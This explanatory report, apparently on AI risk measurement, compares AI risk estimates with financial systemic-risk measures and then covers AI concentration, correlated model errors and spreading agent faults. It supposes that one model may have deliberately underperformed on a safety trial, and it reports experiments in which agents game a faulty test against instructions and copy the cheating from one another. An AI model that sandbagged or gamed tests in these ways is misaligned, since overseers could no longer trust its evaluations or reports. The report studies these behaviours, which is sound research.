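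A lack of attacks sets a loose upper limit on the yearly chance of one. Thirty years without an attack would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance of up to about 10%. That range is far too wide to show whether a new model has raised the chance from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the record covers years when the newest models didn't exist.

The Reactor Safety Study also had to estimate the risk of an event that had never happened, but it could use records of how individual parts had performed. Biology mostly lacks even those records. Some stages of making a biological weapon depend mainly on information, and others on materials and practical laboratory skill. The published tests focus on the stages that depend on information.

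In a made-up example, a novice must pass all four stages of a task, with a 50% chance at one informational stage and a 5% chance at each of three practical stages. The overall chance is 1 in 16,000. A model that makes the informational stage certain doubles the overall chance to 1 in 8,000, and more help with information can't raise it further. A model that doubles the chance at each practical stage raises the overall chance eightfold, to 1 in 2,000. A test that covers only information would miss this more dangerous model. Some practical stages can also be completed by more than one route, so a low chance on one route can make the whole stage look harder than it is.

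No available indicator passes all three tests and also covers the whole process:

- The long-form questions that OpenAI used on early planning have become saturated.
- The Virology Capabilities Test, on which the best models score about 52% and experts about 22%, still separates models and several companies use it, but it covers only part of the process.
- Anthropic's trials with people come closest to the full process, but only Anthropic runs them, and outsiders can't repeat them.

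In those trials, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the figures were published without confidence intervals, so both the increase from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and the decrease with Opus 4.6 could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

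Researchers can still make conditional estimates. Murray and colleagues cite work by Righetti and by Halstead and Righetti, who calculate how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if a trial found a given increase in novices' abilities. Such estimates help companies decide in advance which trial results should worry them. They don't show how likely anyone is to attempt an attack, which no laboratory trial can measure. For now, experts have to judge that likelihood without a record of attacks to check their judgement against.

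### Scenario models and Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of calculating expected harm. Scenario models, such as those of Murray and colleagues, follow one attack at a time from the first attempt to the damage. The alternative is a Bayesian network that represents the wider system, including defences and other conditions that influence many attacks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts affect the probability of others. The two approaches differ mainly in what they represent, since Murray and colleagues also use small Bayesian networks for their calculations.

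A Bayesian network makes it easy to update an estimate with new evidence. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a model can break into well-defended hospitals. A capable model would pass a certain test 80% of the time and an incapable one 10%. If the model passes, the probability rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. If it fails, the probability drops to about 5%.

Networks can also represent causes that several steps share. If an attack has ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If all ten depend on the same skill, so that a model passes either every step or none, the attack succeeds half the time. Real models are somewhere in between, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by asking about each step on the assumption that the previous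 one succeeded. But they don't let the number of attackers rise as attacks become more likely to succeed, although it surely would.

Large Bayesian networks require many estimates. An outcome influenced by three yes-or-no factors requires eight probabilities, and one influenced by ten requires 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond. Jackson and colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks to set cyber thresholds, but illustrated their approach only with phishing.

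A scenario model is easier for a hospital's security team to use because it shows which step of an attack to block. But several chosen scenarios cover only part of the danger, so their total is best read as a lower limit on gross harm. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough needs an upper limit. Murray and colleagues' method also tends to underestimate extreme disasters, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not how far individual attacks can exceed it.

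Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured using several models instead of looking for the best one. If the estimated yearly harm is $5 billion in one model and $50 billion in another, but faster patching prevents more of it than staff training in both, hospitals can still prioritise faster patching. The agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same $500 billion baseline or the same nine experts.

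### Are rough numbers worse than none?

Several experts at the workshop doubted whether detailed models were worth building with such poor data, and Jackson and colleagues warn of "a false sense of accuracy". A figure like $67.90 billion looks far more certain than it is. It is also easy to manipulate. If a model multiplies ten estimates and a company lowers each by a fifth, the result falls by almost 90%, although no single change looks unreasonable.

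Murray and colleagues reply that writing down numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. A company that releases a model has already judged the added harm acceptable, whether or not it has estimated that harm numerically. If it says only that the risk is not "significant", nobody can check the estimates behind that conclusion. Murray and colleagues still advise against using their own exact figures to make decisions.

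The history of the Reactor Safety Study supports both sides. The study's confident summary misled readers, but Lewis and colleagues could identify the bad calculations because Rasmussen's team had written them down. The NRC could then keep the method and correct how it used the numbers. Anterola and colleagues have published every input, including the two conflicting success rates, which allows similar scrutiny. They have not yet run the simulation that would combine the uncertainties, so their range reflects only uncertainty in the baseline.

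Publishing the numbers seems better, as long as the range is as prominent as the central figure and companies don't treat a narrow pass as proof of safety. When the evidence is weak, coarse bands may be enough. Wisakanto and colleagues, whom Murray and colleagues cite, use risk bands that each span at least a factor of ten. A band of $10 billion to $100 billion would convey most of what the cyber calculation supports about gross harm under public access.

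Estimates should also improve as researchers compare them with events. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly figures show no such rise, the modelers have to review their assumptions. The estimated rise of $67.9 billion would be harder to check, because it is only 14% of a total that nobody knows to within a factor of two. Repeating the same victim survey every year could still detect a rise of that size, because an error that stayed the same would mostly cancel out. To attribute the rise to AI, investigators would also have to record whether attackers used a model, which the usual databases of software flaws don't include.

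## How finance measures systemic risk

The expected-harm formula treats each attack as a separate event, so it can't show whether one failure will set off others. Economists have studied this problem in banks, especially since the 2008 crisis. Two of their best-known measures, ΔCoVaR and SRISK, rely on share prices. Bank regulators mostly use a score based on balance sheets, along with stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical crisis.

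### ΔCoVaR

Banks commonly measure their own risk with value at risk (VaR), a loss they should exceed only rarely. If a bank's 99% weekly VaR is 12%, its shares should lose more than 12% of their value in only one week in 100. VaR describes the bank in isolation and doesn't measure whether its bad weeks coincide with bad weeks elsewhere.

Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, extended the idea to the whole financial system. They published an early version on September 5, 2008, ten days before the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. CoVaR, in which "Co" stands for "conditional", is the system's VaR when one bank is in a particular state. Their main measure is the difference between two such states:

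- ΔCoVaR = system's VaR when the bank is in distress − system's VaR when the bank is in its median state

Here, a bank is in distress when its loss equals its own VaR. Suppose the system's 99% weekly VaR is 6% when Bank A has a typical week and 10% when Bank A has a one-in-100 bad week. Bank A's ΔCoVaR is the difference, 4 percentage points. To compare large banks with small ones, Adrian and Brunnermeier multiply ΔCoVaR by the market value of the bank's shares. If Bank A's shares are worth $50 billion, the result is $2 billion.

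They estimate ΔCoVaR mainly with quantile regression. An ordinary regression line runs through the average of the data, whereas this one marks a level that the system's losses exceed only 1% of the time. Its slope, β, shows how quickly the system's VaR rises with the bank's losses:

- ΔCoVaR = β × (bank's VaR − bank's median loss)

Bank A has a VaR of 12%, a median loss of zero and a slope of one third, so its ΔCoVaR is again 4 points. Bank B might have a VaR of 20% but a slope of only 0.1, because most of its losses come from its own bad loans. Its ΔCoVaR would be 2 points, making it riskier for its shareholders but less closely tied to trouble in the system. In Adrian and Brunnermeier's data, an institution's VaR was only weakly related to its ΔCoVaR. Regulators who examine only each bank's own risk can therefore miss the banks most closely tied to trouble in the system.

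It also matters whether the measure conditions on the firm's distress or the system's. A venture capital firm will probably do badly when the whole system is in trouble, but its own bad weeks usually come from a few failed start-ups and are little guide to how other firms are doing. Conditioning on the system's distress would make the firm look like a source of systemic risk when it is only exposed to it.

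ΔCoVaR also works for groups of small firms. If Bank A split into ten identical banks, each would still have a ΔCoVaR of 4 points, because all ten would have their bad weeks together. Adrian and Brunnermeier call such firms "systemic as a herd". The failure of one wouldn't destabilize the system, but distress at one would mean the other nine were probably in trouble too. In dollars, each bank would account for only $0.2 billion of the original $2 billion, so a regulator who ranked banks by the dollar figure alone could overlook them.

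A high ΔCoVaR doesn't prove that a bank's distress causes losses elsewhere. If every bank holds the same mortgage bonds and their price collapses, all the banks can have a high ΔCoVaR, including some whose failure would hurt nobody else. Adrian and Brunnermeier advise regulators not to use the measure as an explicit target or as a basis for taxing risky banks.

Relying on share prices creates another problem, because markets are often calmest while risk is building up. During the credit boom of 2003 to 2006, ΔCoVaR was low even though banks were becoming more vulnerable. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore built a forward-looking version, which predicts ΔCoVaR up to two years ahead from features such as a bank's size, debt relative to equity and dependence on short-term funding. Using only data up to the end of 2006, this version explained more than a third of the variation in institutions'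 ΔCoVaR during the crisis, while the institutions' own VaR had no predictive power.

The result is impressive, but the researchers forecast ΔCoVaR, not the timing or cost of a crisis. Their forecast helped to identify the institutions whose distress would coincide with the system's.

The estimates also rely on very few bad weeks. Adrian and Brunnermeier used data on 1,823 institutions from 1971 to 2013. The longest record covers 2,209 weeks, only 22 of which are in the worst 1%. An institution with the minimum record of 260 weeks would have two or three such weeks.

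### SRISK

Marginal expected shortfall (MES) reverses the condition in ΔCoVaR by measuring the average fall in a bank's share price on days when the whole market does very badly, such as the worst 5% of days. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, use a one-month version called LRMES, which is the expected fall in a bank's share price if the market drops by more than 10% over the month. They simulate many possible months, keep those with such a drop, and average the fall in the bank's share price across them.

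LRMES by itself ignores how much a bank has borrowed. A 40% fall in the share price may be harmless to a bank with little debt and ruinous to one with a lot. SRISK combines the two to estimate how much capital the bank would lack in a crisis:

- SRISK = kD − (1 − k)W(1 − LRMES)

D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its equity, and k is the share of assets it should fund with equity. Brownlees and Engle set k at 8%, roughly what well-run large banks maintain in normal times. The formula gives the equity a bank would need in a crisis minus the equity it would have left, assuming its debt doesn't change.

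A bank with $900 billion of debt, $100 billion of equity and an LRMES of 40% has an SRISK of (0.08 × 900) − (0.92 × 100 × 0.6) = 72 − 55.2, or $16.8 billion. The balance sheet gives the same shortfall. After losing 40% of its equity in the crisis, the bank has $60 billion of equity and $960 billion of assets. It needs equity equal to 8% of those assets, or $76.8 billion, so it is $16.8 billion short.

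| Fall in equity | Equity left | Equity needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 billion | $80.0 billion | Surplus of $20.0 billion |
| 20% | $80 billion | $78.4 billion | Surplus of $1.6 billion |
| 40% | $60 billion | $76.8 billion | Shortfall of $16.8 billion |
| 60% | $40 billion | $75.2 billion | Shortfall of $35.2 billion |

The amount depends heavily on k. NYU Stern's V-Lab, which publishes SRISK figures, uses 8% for American, Asian and African firms but 5.5% for European ones because accounting standards differ. At 5.5%, the bank in the example would have a surplus of $7.2 billion after the same crisis. Brownlees and Engle found that the ranking of banks stays much the same for reasonable values of k, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures.

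The total for the whole system is the sum of the shortfalls, ignoring any surpluses. If a second bank had a $20 billion surplus, the total would still be $16.8 billion, because in a crisis the healthy bank's capital is unlikely to reach the failing one.

From January 2005 to July 2007, total US SRISK was about $100 billion. It then quadrupled in about six months and peaked at about $800 billion in September 2008. In early 2005, the firms with the highest SRISK included Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Three years later, Bear Stearns had to sell itself to JP Morgan, and within months Lehman was bankrupt and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were under government control.

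But the total gave no warning before July 2007, when the mortgage crisis was already becoming visible. The early figures also missed some weak firms. Citigroup and the insurer AIG appeared to have enough capital until mid-2007, yet both were among the top five contributors to the total by early 2009. One possible reason is that SRISK leaves out commitments that don't appear on a firm's balance sheet, a limitation Brownlees and Engle acknowledge.

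They also tested whether SRISK in March 2008 predicted how much support firms later drew from official rescue programmes. Of the 95 firms tested, 40 drew support. A model using the firms' size, volatility, industry and recent share losses explained 18.2% of the variation, and adding SRISK raised this to 21.5%, so SRISK adds a little information. Support is an imperfect measure of need, because politics and firms' own incentives influenced who received it.

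### The Basel score

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, chose not to rely on models like these to identify the most important banks. It considered them too new and was unsure how robust their results were. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out a simpler score based on 13 indicators in five categories, each worth 20%:

- size, measured by total exposures
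- cross-border activity, measured by claims and liabilities abroad
- interconnectedness, measured by lending to other financial firms, borrowing from them, and securities the bank has issued
- substitutability, measured by payments, assets held for clients, help with issuing securities, and trading volume
- complexity, measured by derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale

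This method resembles the 2009 guidance from the IMF, BIS and FSB, but adds complexity and cross-border activity as factors. It measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail.

Regulators score a bank on each indicator by dividing its amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiplying by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300. They average the indicator scores within each category, giving lower weights to two of the substitutability indicators, and then average the five category scores.

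An earlier Basel Committee text, written when there were 12 indicators, works through an invented bank:

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Size | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 208 |
| Substitutability | 837, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | 392 |
| Cross-border activity | 62.5 |
| Average | 283 |

The bank holds a fifth of the client assets in the sample, which pushes up its substitutability score. Without the cap, its overall score would be 350. The Committee introduced the cap after finding that this category had a greater effect than intended on banks that dominate payments, custody and underwriting. The drawback is that once a bank's substitutability score reaches 500, it no longer rises if the bank becomes harder to replace.

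A score of 130 puts a bank on the list of global systemically important banks. Listed banks are sorted into buckets 100 points wide, and banks in higher buckets must hold more capital. The table combines the Committee's rules with the 2026 list, which the FSB published on November 25, as described in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
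|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The percentages apply to risk-weighted assets, in which riskier assets count for more. A bank with $1 trillion of these needs another $5 billion of capital if it moves up from bucket 2 to bucket 3. The same 29 banks were on the list in 2025, but BNP Paribas has since moved up to bucket 3 and the Japanese group MUFG has moved down to bucket 1.

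The Basel Committee deliberately left the top bucket empty so that the largest banks would face a steep increase in capital requirements if they grew further. If a bank ever enters it, regulators will add another bucket above, so the scale won't saturate as AI benchmarks do.

### When every bank doubles in size

The score doesn't rise when all banks grow at the same rate, because it depends on each bank's share of the total. The bank in the example has exposures of €2 trillion out of €80 trillion, which gives a size score of 250. If every bank doubles in size, it has €4 trillion out of €160 trillion and still scores 250. The same holds for the other indicators, so no bank's score changes, even though a failure could do far more damage.

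A bank's score can also fall when only other banks change. If other banks add a total of €20 trillion in exposures, the €2 trillion bank's size score falls from 250 to 200, though the bank is no safer. ECB (2023) notes that scores depend on the rest of the sample.

SRISK accounts for a bank's size. If a bank doubles both its debt and its equity, its shortfall rises from $16.8 billion to $33.6 billion, provided LRMES stays the same. Its ΔCoVaR could stay the same in percentage points, but the dollar version would double.

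US regulators calculate a second score that multiplies each bank's amounts by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by a world total. This score captures growth across the whole industry, but it also rises when a bank only keeps pace with the economy. If a bank and the economy both grow by 4% a year, the bank's score rises by 48% in ten years, even though the bank is no larger relative to the economy that would bear its failure. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that economic growth has raised American banks' capital requirements in this way. Their arithmetic is sound, though they write for a group that represents the largest US banks, which would benefit from lower requirements.

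In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed adjusting the coefficients every year for economic growth and inflation. This would measure banks against the economy instead of against one another. If every bank doubled in size while the economy grew by 10%, scores would rise by about 82%. If the economy also doubled, scores would stay the same. This is better for tracking risk over time than either older method, because scores would rise whenever banks as a group grew faster than the economy.

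### Shrinking at the end of the year

The Basel score has traditionally used figures from the last day of a bank's financial year. A bank with a score of 335 could cut every indicator by 2% in late December, report a score of 328, and rebuild its positions in January. The lower score would move the bank from bucket 3 to bucket 2. With $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would need $5 billion less capital.

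Banks do appear to shrink at year-end to lower their scores. Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in a study for Germany's central bank, found that global systemically important banks cut their year-end exposures by about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year. The pattern was strongest among banks near a bucket boundary or with high capital surcharges. This is good evidence of gaming, since there is no reason to expect an ordinary seasonal fall in business to cluster near the boundaries. But other banks shrink at year-end too, so not all of the fall is an attempt to lower the score. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee's research attributed about half of the contraction to window dressing.

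In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the whole year, and said daily averages would remove the incentive for banks to shrink briefly at year-end, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024). If a bank shrank by 2% for two weeks, its daily average would fall by less than 0.1%. To lower its score by much, it would have to stay smaller for most of the year, which is what regulators want.

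The banks' trade association disagrees, arguing that regulators need more research into why balance sheets shrink at year-end, that banks have little scope to manipulate a relative score, and that the Committee should avoid daily or monthly averages (IIF, 2024). More frequent reporting costs more, but even limited scope for manipulation can be valuable to a bank just above a boundary, because it needs to lower its score by only a few points.

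The reform has been slow. The Basel Committee (2025) still used year-end figures for its 2025 assessment and had not finalised the change by mid-2026. The Federal Reserve's March proposal would also average some indicators and, according to Forvis Mazars' *U.S. Reg Capital Framework Targeted Recalibration with Strategic Implications*, narrow the score bands. A bank that slipped below a boundary would then save less capital, so it would have less reason to lower its score.

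### Stress tests

A stress test starts with an imagined crisis. Regulators might specify a recession in which unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by 30%. They or the banks then estimate the losses on each type of loan and investment, subtract them from each bank's capital, and check whether enough remains.

Regulators rewrite the scenarios regularly because the dangers change, but they always measure how much capital a bank would have left. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of capital and must keep at least $60 billion. In the first year, regulators test a recession, which would cost the bank $30 billion and leave it with $70 billion. The next year, they test a sudden rise in interest rates, which would cost it $45 billion and leave it with $55 billion, $5 billion below the minimum. Regulators can respond to either result by making the bank raise capital or pay smaller dividends.

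The two results don't show whether the bank became weaker, because the scenario changed as well. To find out, regulators could apply the recession scenario to the second year's balance sheet. If the bank would now lose $40 billion instead of $30 billion, it has become more vulnerable to a recession.

A basic stress test measures how a crisis would affect a bank, not how the bank's failure would affect others. It can also make a bank look safe if the scenario leaves out the crisis that later occurs. But regulators have access to confidential details about banks' loans, whereas Brownlees and Engle describe SRISK as a similar calculation that uses only public information.

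How safe a bank looks can depend heavily on whether regulators compare its equity with its total assets or its risk-weighted assets. After its 40% fall in equity, the bank in the SRISK example has $60 billion of equity and $960 billion of total assets, a ratio of 6.25%. If its risk-weighted assets are $400 billion, the ratio is 15%, which looks much safer. Acharya, Engle and Pierret, whom Brownlees and Engle cite, compared SRISK with official stress tests. In US tests, the two methods produced similar rankings of banks when the researchers measured shortfalls against total assets, but very different rankings when they used risk-weighted assets. The differences were greater in Europe.

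Risk weights are useful because a government bond is usually safer than a business loan, but the weights can be wrong. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives the example of highly rated mortgage securities, which banks held before 2008 partly because they paid more than other assets with the same risk weight. A stress test that relied on those weights would have made the banks look safer than they were.

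### How well the measures predict crises

Economists have never agreed on a single measure of systemic risk. Bisias, Flood and colleagues counted 31 in *A Survey of Systemic Risk Analytics* (2012), published by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. Brownlees and Engle found that firm rankings from one measure, SRISK, usually correlated positively but modestly with those from other measures. The rankings may differ because the measures capture different kinds of danger, but the differences leave regulators unsure which bank to worry about first.

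*Systemic risk and the macroeconomy* (Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt, 2016) tested how well 19 measures of systemic risk predicted later changes in industrial production and other parts of the US and European economies. It focused on the worst outcomes, because a measure of systemic risk should help predict deep recessions even if it is of little use in ordinary years. An earlier draft (Giglio, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) reported that individual measures had little predictive power, but that indexes combining them predicted later shocks, including in data the researchers hadn't used to build the indexes.

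The study also supports the idea that banks are special. Volatile share prices in the financial sector predicted severe downturns, but volatility among other companies did not, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. If the measures had only picked up general nervousness in the stock market, both kinds of volatility should have predicted downturns.

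Brownlees and Engle object to the negative result for individual measures. The main US test covered 1946 to 2011, a period in which they count only three financial crises, so there were few chances to see whether a measure worked. The test also included a one-day version of MES but not SRISK. In their own tests, a rise in total SRISK predicted lower industrial production and higher unemployment over the following year, with stronger results at longer horizons. But their data cover only 2003 to 2012, which includes just one major crisis, so these results are weak evidence that SRISK would predict the next one.

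Crises also make risk measurements less reliable. *Model risk of risk models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016) found that models forecasting systemic and market risk gave similar results in calm periods but diverged sharply when markets were in distress. An earlier version by Danielsson and colleagues adds that there is no obvious way to tell which model is best at such times. Suppose two models put a bank's possible loss at $10 billion and $11 billion in a quiet year, but at $20 billion and $60 billion in a crisis. A regulator's choice of model would change the estimate by $1 billion in the quiet year and by $40 billion in the crisis.

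The Basel score is steadier because it doesn't depend on market prices, but it is slower to reflect changes at a bank. The list published in November 2025 used figures from the end of 2024, so a bank that grew quickly in early 2025 would have kept its old score for most of two years. Using several measures therefore seems sensible, since balance sheets can show which banks would do the most damage if they failed, and market prices can show when investors have begun to worry about them.

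### What makes finance measurable

All these methods depend on data that other fields often lack. Investors reprice a listed bank's shares every trading day, so economists can update ΔCoVaR and SRISK without waiting for the bank to report anything. Prices can be badly wrong, as they were before 2008, but a bank can't easily set its share price to satisfy a regulator.

The Basel rules also say that every bank with exposures above €200 billion should publish all 13 indicators, even if its score is too low for the list. The Basel Committee publishes the totals and cutoffs, so outsiders can recalculate any bank's score. These disclosures help banks work out how much to shrink in December, but they have also let researchers detect the shrinking.

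Financial crises recur often enough to provide some evidence for testing measures of systemic risk. Adrian and Brunnermeier's data cover six recessions, as well as episodes of financial stress in 1987, 1994, 1997, 1998, 2000, 2008 and 2011. By Brownlees and Engle's stricter standard, there were far fewer crises, which is why economists still disagree about how well the measures predict. They can still check a measure against several past failures and see which firms needed rescuing.

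Finally, financial losses have a common unit. A bank may lose money on mortgages, an insurer on guarantees and a broker on shares, but economists can express all the losses in dollars, add them up and compare the total with the capital available to absorb it. A regulator who finds a $16.8 billion shortfall knows roughly how much capital would fill it.

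## Measuring shared dependence and spreading failure in AI

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system to assign beds, and each system fails on 1% of days. Across all ten hospitals, the expected number of failures is 0.1 a day, whether the systems fail independently or the hospitals share one system that fails everywhere at once. But the probability that all ten hospitals have a failure on the same day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, if the systems fail independently, and 1% if they share one system.

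The expected-harm formula gives the same answer in both cases if every failure does the same amount of harm, but failures do more harm when they happen at the same time. Ambulances can go to the other nine hospitals when one hospital's system is down, but they have nowhere to take patients when all ten are down.

Even a small shared cause matters. If a tenth of each hospital's failures come from an update that all ten install, they fail together on 0.1% of days, or about once every three years. To assess this risk, regulators need to know how concentrated the market is, how long customers take to switch, how often different models make the same mistake, and how easily faults pass from one AI system to another.

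### Concentration by model and cloud provider

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. At least 33% must therefore have used both OpenAI's and Google's. Usage shares don't show whether a firm with two providers can switch between them or needs both and would stop working if either failed.

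A more useful figure is the chance that two randomly chosen customers depend on the same provider, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Suppose five model companies each serve a fifth of hospitals. Two randomly chosen hospitals then have a 20% chance of sharing a model company. If three of the companies run on one cloud service and two on another, the hospitals have a 52% chance of sharing a cloud service, so a regulator who looked only at model companies would miss most of the dependence.

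The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. The market for specialised chips is the most concentrated. Most customers never deal with a chipmaker directly, so they may not know which one they depend on.

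Even basic counts of third-party models can mislead, because some firms report an outside model they have modified as third-party, while others report it as their own.

### How long a switch takes

Concentration does less damage if customers can switch providers quickly. If a provider shuts down permanently, a hospital that can switch in an hour loses little service, but one that needs six weeks to connect a new model and test it on patient records loses six weeks of service. Hospitals could measure their switching time by actually switching during a quiet period.

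A drill in which one hospital switches AI providers makes switching look easier than it would be if all of a failed provider's customers switched at once. If a provider with 60% of the market fails, the others have to handle two and a half times their normal work.

Recovery time also matters. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the security company CrowdStrike. The report was written for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers, and each needed manual repair. An AI provider can usually withdraw a bad update centrally, but it can't undo what the model has already done.

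Hospitals that run open-weight models on their own computers can carry on when the developer goes offline. But if the model has a flaw, each hospital has to install the fix separately, and the developer may not know which hospitals use the model.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying from different companies helps only if their models fail differently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

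| Models | Questions | Agreement when both wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Bradley (2024) had already found in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* that wrong answers were systematically correlated across models.

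More accurate models had more similar errors. Among the 71 models, agreement rose by about 2 percentage points when two models shared a developer, and by about 13 points when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the larger group, sharing a developer or an architecture mattered more than accuracy. A hospital that buys the two best models from rival companies may therefore get less protection than it expects.

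Some of this agreement may come from the tests. Both sets use questions from MMLU, which contains errors. If the answer key is wrong, two good models can both give the right answer and be counted as making the same mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of the "errors" of better models. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so even unrelated models can agree more often than random guessing would predict. But Kim and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and agreement when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. That task has no answer key, though the human ratings they used for comparison were subjective.

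Correlated errors weaken the common practice of using one model to check another. Suppose two models each misdiagnose 10% of patients. If their errors are independent and there are three equally likely wrong diagnoses, they give the same wrong diagnosis to 0.33% of patients. If instead both models misdiagnose the same 5% of patients and give matching diagnoses to 60% of those, they give the same wrong diagnosis to 3% of all patients, nine times as many. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company as the judge.

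Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model. Kim and colleagues simulated its effects in a job market where each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. If every firm used the same model and got the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, about 20% still got none.

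Some of those rejections are correct, because any good model would reject applicants who are unsuited to the job. Peng and Garg, whom Kim and colleagues cite, argue that monoculture can even help applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those with offers have more choice. This argument doesn't apply to hospital outages, because nobody gains when ten systems fail together.

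Diversity can also increase the total number of failures. Suppose five of the ten hospitals switch to an unrelated system that fails on 1.5% of days instead of 1%. Expected failures rise from 0.1 to 0.125 a day, but the chance that all ten hospitals fail together drops from 1% to 0.015%. The five that switched get a less reliable system, while much of the benefit goes to patients elsewhere in the region. Hospitals deciding on their own would therefore tend to choose the more reliable system, and all ten would end up with the same one.

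### Faults that pass from agent to agent

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also copy one another's bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited bypassing the test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete, so writing code designed to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

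For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the cheating first had an effect, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings.

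The gap between 44% and 2% may overstate how much agents influenced each other, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead its neighbours to cheat. Experiments that varied only what agents saw are better evidence of this influence. Adding one accepted cheat to a team's shared record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in the networks, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

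In another experiment, catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A company that measured only the share of cheats its reviewer caught would report over 99% success and miss this spread.

The results differ greatly between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Each network used only one model, whereas a real group of hospitals would probably use several.

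Evaluators could compare networks by the average number of other agents to which each faulty agent passes its fault. If that number is 0.8, a single fault eventually reaches five agents on average, counting the first. At 0.95 it reaches 20, and above 1 it can keep spreading until few unaffected agents are left. Evaluators could estimate the number by planting a harmless fault in one of two identical copies of the hospitals' network and comparing the two.

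### What financial authorities track

Financial regulators have begun to measure dependence on AI, but they know more about who uses it than about what would happen if it failed. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on AI adoption, usually by surveying firms. Fewer than half did so every year, and none more often.

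The Financial Stability Board proposes indicators for several kinds of dependence:

- the share of AI applications that come from outside suppliers
- the number of critical services that rely on one provider, or on closely connected ones
- the cost and time of switching
- the number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use outside AI, and their share of the sector's assets

Regulators lack much of this data. They have trouble judging which AI services are critical, because that depends on how each firm uses them, and few seem to have examined in depth how easily a service could be replaced. There is also no direct measure yet of how AI models interact in markets. Accidental outages may help, because they show how much people were relying on a service without the need for a survey. The Financial Stability Board cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found links between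 ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price volatility and trading costs.

Cecchetti and colleagues matched 11 existing features of AI with five sources of systemic risk in finance, such as common exposures and a lack of substitutes. They judged that the difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five, and that concentration and the use of similar models each contribute to four. This checklist is useful, but it doesn't measure the size of any risk. They also note that AI providers are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU, which limits what European financial regulators can demand from them.

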